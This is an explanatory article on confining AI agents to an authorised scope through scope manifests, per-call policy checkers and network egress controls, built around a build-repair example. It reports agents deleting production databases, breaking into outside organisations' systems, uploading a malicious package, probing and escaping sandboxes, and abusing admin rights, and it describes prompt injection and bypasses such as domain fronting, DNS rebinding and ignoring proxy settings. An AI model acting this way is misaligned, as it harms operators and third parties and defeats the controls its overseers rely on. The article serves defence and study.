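# Keeping AI agents within an authorised scope: network restrictions and the separation of reasoning from execution

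## What an AI agent consists of and what it means to stay in scope

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, proposing an action, receiving the result as text and then proposing another. Users give coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code a command line, files, a network connection and often credentials for other systems. An agent's scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its operator has authorised for a given task. Agents sometimes act outside it. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the systems of outside organisations, and agents in everyday use have deleted data that nobody asked them to touch.

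As a running example, suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing build in one of its code repositories. A build is the automatic process that turns source code into a working program and tests it. The agent needs access to the repository host, which stores the code; a package mirror, an internal server with copies of the public software libraries the code depends on; and the issue tracker, where staff have described the fault. It needs nothing else on the company's network.

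### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a turn of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The build repair would follow the same steps. It would start in the harness, the ordinary program that calls the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. The harness would assemble a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the environment and, at the end, the user's request to repair the build.

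The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it might request the shell tool with the command that starts the build. So far the model has only produced text. The harness reads the request and runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. Suppose the build fails with an error because the mirror does not have version 4.2 of some library. The harness appends the tool call and the error text to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a final message and the turn ends.

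A survey by Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, expresses the same loop in notation. An action *a*, applied to the current context *C*, gives an output *y* = *a*(*C*). A separate update then writes *y* into the context, and the loop repeats until a stop condition is met. The update matters most for security because it puts every tool's output in the same *C* as the operator's instructions, and the model's next action depends on all of it.

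The model and its harness form the reasoning component, which decides what to do. The sandbox and the tools form the execution component, which carries it out. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, call the line between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened" the execution boundary, and describe it as "the only place enforcement is possible". Taken literally, that is slightly too strong, since a firewall can also stop a command that has already started. But a rule enforced by software has to act on the tool call or its effects, because before the tool call there is only text.

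The prompt also describes the sandbox, and this description is easy to confuse with the sandbox itself. Codex sends the model a message about which folders it may write to and whether it has network access. Bolin notes that this message covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools to a model, run outside the Codex sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. If the company connects its issue tracker through MCP, the Codex sandbox restricts the agent's shell commands but not its requests to the tracker.

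### Three meanings of scope

"The agent was only supposed to touch that repository" can refer to the agent's instructions, the network or the agent's credentials. The instructions tell the agent what to do. The network determines which machines a program in the sandbox can connect to. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity or grant access, and they determine what the agent can do on those machines once it has connected.

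In the build repair, the operator names one repository, but the agent may be able to change others. The network rules, if someone has written any, allow access to the repository host, which serves all the company's repositories from the same address. Only the credential can then limit the agent to the named repository. If a developer has lent the agent a personal token, the agent can change whatever the developer can.

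In a case from April 2026, all three differed. PocketOS, a software company whose cloud provider was Railway, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to delete a Railway storage volume, which held the production database.

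Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, acknowledges that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Sandboxing was hardly at issue, because the agent could reach Railway's API and called it. The agent used a token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, had created the token to add and remove custom domains and did not know that it carried authority over everything else. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide access, the broadest level Railway offers, and adds that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

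The instructions covered a routine task in staging, but the network let the agent reach Railway's production controls, and the credential covered the whole account. Either a token limited to the staging environment or a network rule that excluded Railway's interface would have stopped the deletion, whatever the model had concluded. Railway recovered the data and has since extended its dashboard's 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the interface.

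### How agents leave their scope

Prompt injection is the cause that involves an attacker. It is text in a web page, file or message that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, distinguish a direct form, in which a user's input overrides the developer's instructions, from an indirect form, in which the hostile text arrives in a tool's output. They add that a tool's description can also carry hostile text, even before the tool has run. In the build repair, anyone who can comment on an issue or publish a library can put text into the agent's context. For example, a comment might pose as a maintainer's request that the agent also change the repository's access settings. Codex marks the items in its opening prompt with roles, from system and developer down to user and assistant,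 but a role only indicates how much weight the model should give the text.

An agent can also leave its scope with no attacker present, because it is wrong about where it is or what is in bounds. Anthropic, in an alignment assessment of four of the 2026 incidents, describes cybersecurity tests whose prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company. It took the company to be in scope anyway, because it could reach it from the exercise network and because the name matched that of the fictional target. The model had inferred permission from reachability, which is to say that it had taken one meaning of scope for another. (A wrong statement about the network does not lie behind every incident. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic's *Improving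 our alignment and security efforts* mentions, the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.)

There is dispute over how far false beliefs explain the incidents. Anthropic first attributed them to models believing that real targets were part of a simulation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on what the models said. Evidence from Claude Mythos 5 casts doubt on the earlier explanation. Fresh copies of the model, shown each tool output from the incident in isolation, judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgement in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The researchers then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading a malicious package, adding signs that the network was real. The share of continuations in which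 the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

If an agent's behaviour stays the same when its stated belief changes, something else is driving the behaviour, most likely persistence. The agent keeps pursuing its task after the intended means have failed, and turns to unintended ones. OpenAI's technical report on an incident involving its agents found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the test they were taking had never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another over a channel they had improvised, 93% were among these unsolved ones. The longer the agents could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox.

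Training can teach an agent to exceed its scope. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward for it. An agent could overstep in a similar way during the build repair, where version 4.2 of the library is missing from the mirror. It could report that or try another version, but it could also search for the file in places nobody mentioned, using any credentials it finds along the way.

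Agents also exceed their scope in milder ways during ordinary work. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran four agent products on 500 harmless tasks. They counted an action as overeager if the prompt had not authorised it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a location on a list of sensitive ones. When asked to tidy a folder of five files, three of the four products deleted the rubbish and also an old settings file that held the only copy of the production credentials. Depending on the product and model, between 0.2% and 27.7% of runs included at least one overeager action. *SNARE* (2026) reports a figure of 19.51% for its own set of harmless tasks, but its method searches for scenarios that bring out the behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use.

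### What an instruction can address

An instruction helps most when the agent believes something false, provided that the instruction is true. When Anthropic added clues to the Opus 4.7 transcript that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. In every continuation, a single line stating that a host was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. But operators can only write down what they know. In these tests, the false statement about internet access came from the prompt, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

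An instruction to stay in scope makes an agent less likely to persist in out-of-scope work, but the effect fades as the agent continues. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one further step of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three steps did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The fading matters for a rule at the top of a prompt, because hundreds of tool calls may follow it.

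Other measurements point the same way but are harder to read:

- OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the harness and system prompt of its commercial Codex product could cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline. That is a large effect. It belongs to the harness and the prompt together, so it does not show what the words alone achieved.
- Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from 76 paired tasks in Claude Code. With the model GLM-4.6 the overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 3.9% to 15.8%. When they varied four other features of the tasks at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The larger number describes tasks that are unusually sensitive to the wording.
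- In the same study the choice of product mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. (The OpenHands figure leaves out runs that timed out.)

Better models also reduce harmful actions but don't eliminate them. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

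An instruction to stay in scope protects least against prompt injection, because the attack is itself an instruction. A line telling the model to ignore commands in files enters the same context as those commands, and the model has to weigh one against the other. Lee and Lee note from earlier work that training a model to rank instructions by their source makes it more robust but still vulnerable. They also compared a rule written in the prompt with one enforced at the tool call, using data that the agent was not supposed to see. The protected fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases with the prompt rule and in none with enforcement. The comparison is partly unfair, since a sentence in the prompt cannot keep data out of that prompt. Enforcement still let through sensitive values outside the named fields in 7 of 7 cases.

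### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight principles for designing protection into shared computers, and two of them underlie most of the work on enforcing limits on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For Saltzer and Schroeder, its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It does this whether the cause is an injected comment, a false belief or a persistent search for a missing library. The agent repairing the build should be allowed only to change one repository and to read from the mirror and the tracker, and these permissions should end when the build passes.

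Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing an earlier check's result to save time, because the authority may have changed since. In the build repair, the check has to cover both the shell commands that run inside the sandbox and the issue-tracker tool that runs outside it.

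## Writing the scope as rules and checking each tool call

Complete mediation requires checking every access, which requires a rule to check it against. A colleague would understand "Repair the failing build in the payments repository", but a program cannot check a proposed command against that instruction. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes that every agent run begin with a scope manifest, a signed, machine-readable list of authorised targets, prohibited destinations, permitted data classes and allowed actions, with an expiry time.

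### From a request to a manifest

For the build repair, an operator might write:

```
task: repair the failing build in the payments repository
authorised_targets:
  repository_host: payments
  package_mirror: all packages
  issue_tracker: issue 4127
prohibited_destinations: production systems, other repositories
data_classes: source code, build logs, issue text
permitted_actions:
  repository_host: read, push to branch fix-build
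  package_mirror: read
  issue_tracker: read
  sandbox: edit files, run the build
expires: 5 December 2026, 18:00 UTC
```

Writing the manifest forces the operator to settle questions that the request left open, such as whether the agent may push to the main branch or reply on the issue. Under this manifest it may do neither. It pushes to its own branch, and a person decides whether to merge the change.

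Targets need exact identifiers because names can be ambiguous. In a May 2026 security evaluation that Raftari describes from press reports, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Google's Gemini guessed a password and broke into the real company's systems. Checking the target's address would have revealed the mismatch.

The list of prohibited destinations protects against later edits to the manifest. A default-deny checker already refuses everything the manifest leaves out, but someone might later widen the targets to cover the whole repository host. The prohibition would then still block the other repositories, as long as the checker gives prohibitions precedence. The data classes are the hardest line to enforce. A tool call names a file but not the kind of data inside it, so software can only apply this line if someone has labelled the data.

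Raftari turns the manifest into a rule for each proposed action *a*:

Allow(*a*) = [*a* is a permitted action] × [its target is on the list] × [its risk is below a threshold] × [the authorisation is still valid]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the product 0 and the call is refused. A push to the right branch at 18:05 gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Raftari hypothesises that this kind of software enforcement would produce fewer unauthorised actions than written instructions. The paper outlines an experiment to test this but reports no results.

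Under the same proposal, the harness gives the agent explicit ways to stop, such as reporting that it is blocked or asking for a review. An agent that cannot find version 4.2 of its library could then stop without completing the task.

### The check between a proposed call and its execution

With a manifest in place, the harness passes each tool call to a checker before running it. The checker is an ordinary program outside the sandbox. It compares the tool's name and arguments with the rules, then either lets the call through or returns a refusal. The model has no part in the decision, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer.

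Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, give a compact version of such a rule. Their system lets a call to tool *t* with parameters *p*, on behalf of user *u*, run only if all three of these hold:

- *t* ∈ *S*
- *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*)
- *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

*S* is the set of allowed tools. *I* is the call's impact, which is 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. *σ* is the ceiling for the task, which is 0 if a routine scheduler started it, 1 if a human operator did, and 2 if someone has given an explicit override. *c* is a cap on the individual tool. *C* is the response from an outside service that checks which resources the user may touch. If that service doesn't respond, the call fails.

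Suppose an operator starts the build repair, so *σ* = 1, and the repository tool is in *S* with a cap of 2.

- **Permitted:** the agent asks to push a commit to fix-build. The tool is in the set and a push has impact 1. The limit is min(1, 2) = 1, and 1 ≤ 1. The outside service finds the payments repository in the manifest and answers "allow", so the push goes ahead.
- **Refused:** the agent asks to delete an old branch. The tool is the same, but the impact is now 2, and 2 > 1. The checker refuses without consulting the outside service, because it does the cheap comparisons first.

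A push to the billing repository would pass the arithmetic check, since it is also a write with impact 1. Only the outside service can stop it, and the company has to write that service itself.

A different party controls each part of the rule. Whoever sets policy chooses the tools and caps, the caller fixes the ceiling, the tool's author declares the impact, and the outside service decides on resources. The model controls none of them, so an injected comment can change what the agent asks for but not the rules the checker applies. The weak point is the impact scale, which gives the deletion of one temporary test file, Guerin and Guerin's example of a refusal, a score of 2, the same as the deletion of a production database would get. An operator who wants the agent to delete its own temporary files has to raise the ceiling for both.

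Guerin and Guerin tested speed and task completion but report no attack success rate, so it is unknown how well the rule resists attack. They describe the safety as coming "at no cost", and the check takes less than a millisecond. However, the experiment cannot show how many tasks the check prevents an agent from completing, because the conventional agent in their comparison ran behind the same check.

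### Rules written by people and rules written by models

A person can write the rules in advance and others can review them, but the right rule depends on the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agent skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a procedure. One skill was meant to track a user's working sessions and chart them, but it also sent the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history. Sending a report is within scope if the user asked for that, but not if the user only wanted to see a chart.

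Wu and colleagues therefore define an action as exceeding its privilege under a given request if the request does not authorise it, or if the agent could complete the task without it. To test the second condition, they run the skill twice on the same request, once with the action disabled, and have a model judge whether the user's goal was still met. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (9.6%) contained at least one such action. On 200 hand-labelled skills, the method's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%.

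Wu and colleagues then rewrote the skills so that each excessive action ran only when the request called for it. This cut excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks in the test. However, some of these conditions are in the skills' written instructions, so they hold only if the model follows them.

Writing new rules by hand for every request is impractical, so several research systems have a model do it. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model takes the user's request and the list of tools and writes rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the checker blocks any call that matches no rule. For the build repair, the first set might allow the agent to read issue 4127 and the payments repository. After reading the issue, the agent also needs the package mirror, so the model proposes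 an updated set.

An attacker could exploit this step, because the model has now seen text from outside. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules before it applies an update. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that the rules *P* allow. An update from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). An SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can make a logical formula true, checks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If there is none, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval. For example, if the agent could push to any branch, limiting it to fix-build is a narrowing, but adding permission to change the repository's access settings is an expansion, however convincing the comment that prompted it.

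Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of prompt-injection attacks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked no expansions and the results measure how well the model writes rules. The first set of rules alone, which the model wrote before it saw any outside text, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first set and every expansion, the rate was 0%.

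Hand-written rules that drew on extra human knowledge also brought the attack success rate on ASB to 0%. Most of the attacks on ASB that got past the rules the model wrote used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which to trust.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about timing. A model turns the request into a contract before the agent reads anything from outside, and nothing can widen the contract afterwards. The contract specifies what the agent may do, which steps it must complete, where each missing value may come from, and how to verify that a step has worked. If the request is "send the report to the project owner", the contract includes sending the report and leaves the recipient blank, to be filled from a named source such as the staff directory.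 Text in an email can't add a second recipient, because the contract has only one blank for a recipient. Each approval covers one exact call and expires after use.

None of the 949 AgentDojo attacks or 400 ASB attacks succeeded against TraceGrant. Liao and colleagues also ran Progent and an undefended agent with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so readers can compare how much each defence reduces task completion.

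| Test and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, none | 9.64% | 85.28% | 73.10% |
| AgentDojo, Progent | 1.52% | 73.62% | 60.60% |
| AgentDojo, TraceGrant | 0.00% | 80.71% | 77.32% |
| ASB, none | 85.00% | 84.00% | 42.00% |
| ASB, Progent | 4.00% | 78.25% | 68.50% |
| ASB, TraceGrant | 0.00% | 80.50% | 83.00% |

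In the table, Progent lowered task completion on AgentDojo by almost 12 percentage points, whereas Shi and colleagues found that completion stayed at about the undefended level. The true drop may well be smaller than the table suggests, because the models differ and Liao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system. When there was no attack, TraceGrant lowered completion by less than five points on both AgentDojo and ASB. Tasks took 32% longer with TraceGrant on AgentDojo and 41% longer on ASB.

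The zero attack success rates are weaker evidence for the check than they appear. When Liao and colleagues switched off the checks on individual calls, attack success on AgentDojo rose only to 0.76%, so something else was stopping most of the attacks. A more direct experiment skipped the model and submitted 82 unauthorised calls to the checker. The checker rejected all of them with the checks on and 11.4% with them off.

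Both benchmarks also assume an honest user and a hostile outsider. They don't test whether an agent goes outside its scope because it keeps trying to finish a task, and AgentDojo has no task that requires a shell, as the build repair does. A fixed rule should stop a forbidden call whatever the agent's reason for making it, but neither benchmark measures how well rules stop calls made out of persistence.

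### How deployed products set the scope

Commercial products mostly rely on people to set limits and approve actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users configure boundaries such as permitted folders, tools or network hosts, 15 asked for approval during the run, and 14 let people write policies. None used a model to judge each action against the user's original request, although five academic papers propose doing so.

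Products enforce these boundaries at different layers, which Wang and colleagues rank by how hard they are to bypass:

- **Application.** The product's own code does the checking, as with Claude Code's list of blocked commands. A bug or a successful prompt injection can defeat it.
- **Framework.** A layer between the agent and its tools does the checking, as in LangChain and OpenClaw.
- **Operating system.** Claude Code and Codex can run commands under the restrictions built into macOS or Linux. Getting past these takes a flaw in the operating system.
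- **Container or virtual machine.** Manus and Devin give the agent a separate machine, and the agent would have to break out of it.
- **Cloud platform.** Amazon Bedrock applies the access rules of the cloud account itself, which are the hardest to bypass.

The lower layers are hard to bypass, but agents can still get past them. Raftari recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted a test sandbox. The lower layers also have less information about the task. An operating system can keep the agent out of a folder, but it can't distinguish a push to fix-build from a push to main. Most products therefore combine two or three layers.

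Products' default permissions vary just as much. Aider has no sandbox, Claude Code asks before risky actions, and Codex starts with network access turned off. Wang and colleagues link permissive defaults to incidents such as one in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted a production database during development work because its sandbox had write access to production.

Many users write their rules in plain language, in files such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md or Cursor's rules files. These rules are added to the prompt and work only if the model follows them. Wang and colleagues found that the more reliable an enforcement layer is, the more technical skill it takes to write rules for it. An ordinary user who writes "never touch production" gets the weakest protection available, with no warning of this in the product.

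### Commands that hide their effects

The check works on a tool's name and arguments, which may reveal very little about what a shell command will do. In the build repair, the agent is allowed to edit files and run the build, so it could edit the build script and then run it, and the checker would receive the same harmless command as before. Requests to a cloud provider's interface can be just as hard to check. The request that deleted PocketOS's database could look like any other web request if an agent sent it from a shell.

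KAIJU estimates the impact of a shell command by matching it against known patterns, which Guerin and Guerin list as a limitation. They respond that the default policy blocks the shell entirely whenever its declared impact exceeds the task's ceiling, whatever the pattern matching finds. That protects tasks that don't need a shell, but an agent repairing a build needs one.

Another answer is to examine the script before it runs. SkillScope breaks scripts into individual operations, such as reading a file or sending data, and traces how the agent would reach each one. But it only covers behaviour that is visible in the skill's files or shows up in a trial run. Wu and colleagues also exclude attacks hidden in the outside libraries that a script loads, and a build loads many of these.

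A more dependable approach is to use the check only to decide whether a command runs, and to limit its effects in the layers below. The operating system can confine the command to certain files, and an egress proxy can restrict which machines it contacts. These limits apply whatever the command does.

Progent can run as a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools, which requires no changes to the agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in this mode it can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to them don't pass through the proxy. Developers can protect these tools too by adding a few lines to the agent's code.

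### Rules from a model that has read hostile text

If a model writes the rules, an attacker can try to persuade it to write overly permissive ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier version of Progent, which used one prompt to decide whether the rules needed an update and another to write it. An attacker had to get past both prompts, but the defence still depended on a model filtering out malicious instructions. Progent's solver check is meant to address this weakness, and TraceGrant avoids it through the timing of its contract.

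Neither answer helps when the attack stays within the permissions. Liao and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of TraceGrant's design and had them target 100 high-risk cases, and the attacks succeeded in two of them. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had changed the account number in the bill. The contract required the recipient to come from that file, and it did. In the other, the user had asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a letter from the landlord. The contract specified the source of the new amount but had no rule for the recipient, an optional argument of the payment tool, so the attacker could change the recipient.

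The mistake in the rent case can occur in hand-written rules too. Liao and colleagues had compared all 97 of TraceGrant's contracts for AgentDojo with reference versions that people had written and checked, and found none that was too permissive, so those people had evidently overlooked the optional argument as well. A stricter default would fix this by requiring a rule for every argument that can change who or what an action affects. The bill case is harder to fix because the file was the right source for the account number. The system would need a second source, or a user who checks the number.

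The timing does not work for a request such as "do whatever issue 4127 asks for", because the permissions have to come from the issue, which anyone may be able to edit. TraceGrant would refuse steps that appear only in the issue, including legitimate ones. Progent would treat them as expansions of the permissions and ask the user for approval.

### Users who approve without reading

Approval during the run is less safe than it seems. The user knows what they want and can judge each action in context, but people stop reading the prompts and click through them. Wang and colleagues write that one request to restructure a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts in Claude Code. Many products show just the raw command, and some only ask whether to allow "this action".

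Most products offer an "always allow" button to reduce interruptions, and each click permanently enlarges the scope. Progent's rules, by contrast, can only become more restrictive between approvals. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, with any support for narrowing the scope again. An expiry time in the manifest would at least end forgotten permissions.

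The best-supported remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Anthropic reports, in figures cited by Wang and colleagues, that Claude Code produced 84% fewer prompts when it ran commands in a sandbox without asking and prompted only when a command needed to go outside it. The user's safety then depends on the sandbox being set up correctly. Progent also asks rarely, since only 6% of its rule updates on AgentDojo were expansions. RTBAS, a research system, asks only about actions it rates as risky. It stopped every targeted attack in the experiments reported in its paper and reduced usefulness by 2%, but no product in the survey had adopted it.

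Having a model decide on the user's behalf is more doubtful. AutoPermissions, another research system, predicted 85.1% of users' decisions correctly and got about one in seven wrong. It also learns from what users clicked, so if they clicked without reading, it will reproduce those choices.

With fewer prompts, users have a better chance to read each one, but they may still not do so. Raftari suggests measuring this by planting some prohibited requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer rejects. For the build repair, a planted request might be to push to billing instead of payments. A reviewer who approves it adds no protection, and the company would do better to put that rule in the checker.

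## Restricting what the agent can reach over the network

Repairing a build means running code that nobody at the company has read, such as the install scripts of outside libraries. Checking the agent's command does not show which machines that code will contact. A network restriction acts on all traffic leaving the sandbox, whether it comes from the agent itself, a script the agent wrote or a program deep inside a library.

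### One request from the sandbox to its destination

Suppose the agent gives up on version 4.2 of the missing library and tries version 4.1. The package manager, the program that downloads libraries, requests the file from the company's mirror over HTTPS.

**Name lookup.** The package manager uses a DNS server to look up the numerical address for the mirror's name. A DNS filter can block lookups of names that are not on a list, but it has no effect on a program that already has the address. Lookups can also carry data out, one query at a time, as the engineer simedw explains in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*. The sandboxes described there therefore have no DNS, and the proxy does all the lookups.

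**Connection.** The package manager then connects to the address on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. An address filter, such as a firewall, can check the address and port but not the purpose of the connection. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for confining coding agents, gives the example that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. The addresses of outside services also change, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) calls for name-based rules when agents run on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Address rules work better for private networks with fixed addresses, and they cover every protocol.

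HTTPS encrypts its contents with a protocol called TLS. Before the encryption starts, the client names the server it wants in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). A filter can read this name without decrypting anything, but it can't check that the encrypted request is for the same site. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, documentation for the cloud company's agent sandboxes, code can give a permitted name in the handshake and then ask for a different site in the encrypted request. This technique, called domain fronting, works only if both sites share servers and those servers accept the mismatch, which many providers' servers do not. Vercel advises operators to permit specific hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

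**HTTP request.** The encrypted request contains a method (GET to read, POST to send), a path, headers and sometimes a body. To read these, a proxy has to intercept the TLS connection. It generates a certificate for the mirror, signs it with its own certificate authority (CA), and presents it to the package manager, which accepts it because the operator has installed that CA in the sandbox. The proxy then decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it to the real mirror over a second encrypted connection.

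| Stage | Control | What it sees | What it can refuse | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | DNS filter | Hostname | Lookups of unlisted names | Connections made directly to an address |
| Connection | Address filter | Address, port, protocol | Unlisted addresses and ports | Any request to a permitted address |
| Handshake | Server-name check | Hostname the client states | Unlisted names | Requests for another site on the same servers |
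| HTTP request | Decrypting proxy | Method, path, headers, body | Individual requests | Misuse of a permitted request |

A decrypting proxy still needs to check addresses, because a permitted name can point to a dangerous address. On many cloud machines, a request to 169.254.169.254 returns credentials for the machine's own cloud account. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a proxy that looks up each name once, refuses private and cloud-metadata addresses, and then connects to the exact address it checked. If it looked the name up again before connecting, a hostile DNS server could give a harmless address the first time and an internal one the second, an attack called DNS rebinding. Codex checks the address but does not ensure that the connection uses it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this check best-effort and recommends further controls at a lower layer if hostile DNS is a concern.

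### Default deny

With default deny, the operator lists the mirror, the repository host and the tracker, and the network blocks everything else, including sites the operator hasn't thought of. Listing the destinations to block and permitting the rest fails in the build repair because nobody knows in advance where an agent might look for version 4.2.

How a sandbox treats an empty allowlist also matters. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) lists empty allowlists that let everything through as one of the ways sandboxes have failed. In Vercel's product, an empty policy blocks all traffic. So does a policy that contains only blocked address ranges, even if its author meant to allow everything else.

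How a proxy refuses a request affects what the agent does next. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that answers a forbidden request with an HTTP 403 error and a reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. An agent that sees only a timeout may well conclude that the server is down and try again.

### Why a proxy setting is not a boundary

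The easiest way to send traffic through a proxy is to set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which most download tools and programming libraries read. But a program can ignore these variables and connect directly, bypassing the proxy and its rules, and an agent can write such a program in a few lines.

simedw tried this first, then moved the sandbox to a Docker network with no route to the internet. That was better, but DNS still worked, and the sandbox could reach other ports on the proxy and services on the host machine. In the final version, each sandbox has a firewall with exactly one permitted destination, the proxy's address and port. The firewall drops UDP, which carries DNS, and ICMP, which the ping tool uses. A separate rule protects the host's other services, and IPv6 is off because the IPv4 rules would not cover it. The environment variables remain, but only to help programs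 find the proxy.

With no other route out, a program that ignores the proxy setting fails to connect. Products achieve this in different ways:

- On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network environment that has no connection to the user's network, according to Anthropic's current documentation. The proxy runs outside it.
- OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, turns off networking in Docker containers altogether and passes connection requests through a private channel. Its virtual machines have no network device, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains.
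- Vercel redirects all TCP connections and DNS queries to its firewall, so programs do not need a proxy setting.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

The restriction also fails if the agent can edit the rules. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the virtual machine, so even code with full administrator rights inside the machine cannot change it. simedw's firewall also runs on the host, and the design assumes the sandbox has no permission to change firewall rules or use the host's network directly.

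On a developer's laptop, the rules restricting the agent are often stored on the same disk as the code. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks commands from writing to its settings files, even if the user has made the surrounding folder writable. Anthropic warns that if a user turns off file restrictions but keeps network restrictions, a command can edit those settings and widen its own access for the next run. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* points out that file restrictions in turn depend on network restrictions, because an agent with open network access can send out any secret file it can read.

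Convenience features can undo this protection. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may offer to run it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but if they have avoided interruptions by allowing all `curl` commands, a failed `curl` command can run again without a prompt and reach the whole internet. A setting turns the retry off.

Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, does not cover MCP servers. Its list of permitted domains also does not apply to the built-in tool for fetching web pages, which has its own permission rules. An operator who wants one boundary around everything has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

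### An allowlist for the build repair

OpenShell's rules can specify the host, port, calling program, method and path. A simplified list in that style for the build repair would be:

```
default: deny

package_mirror:
  host: mirror.internal    port: 443
  program: package manager
  allow: GET   any path

repository_host:
  host: git.internal       port: 443
  program: git
  allow: GET   /payments.git/info/refs
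         POST  /payments.git/git-upload-pack     # fetch
         POST  /payments.git/git-receive-pack    # push

issue_tracker:
  host: issues.internal    port: 443
  program: tracker client
  allow: GET   /issues/4127
```

The list has no entry for the model provider because, in this example, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. If the harness ran inside the sandbox, the list would need one.

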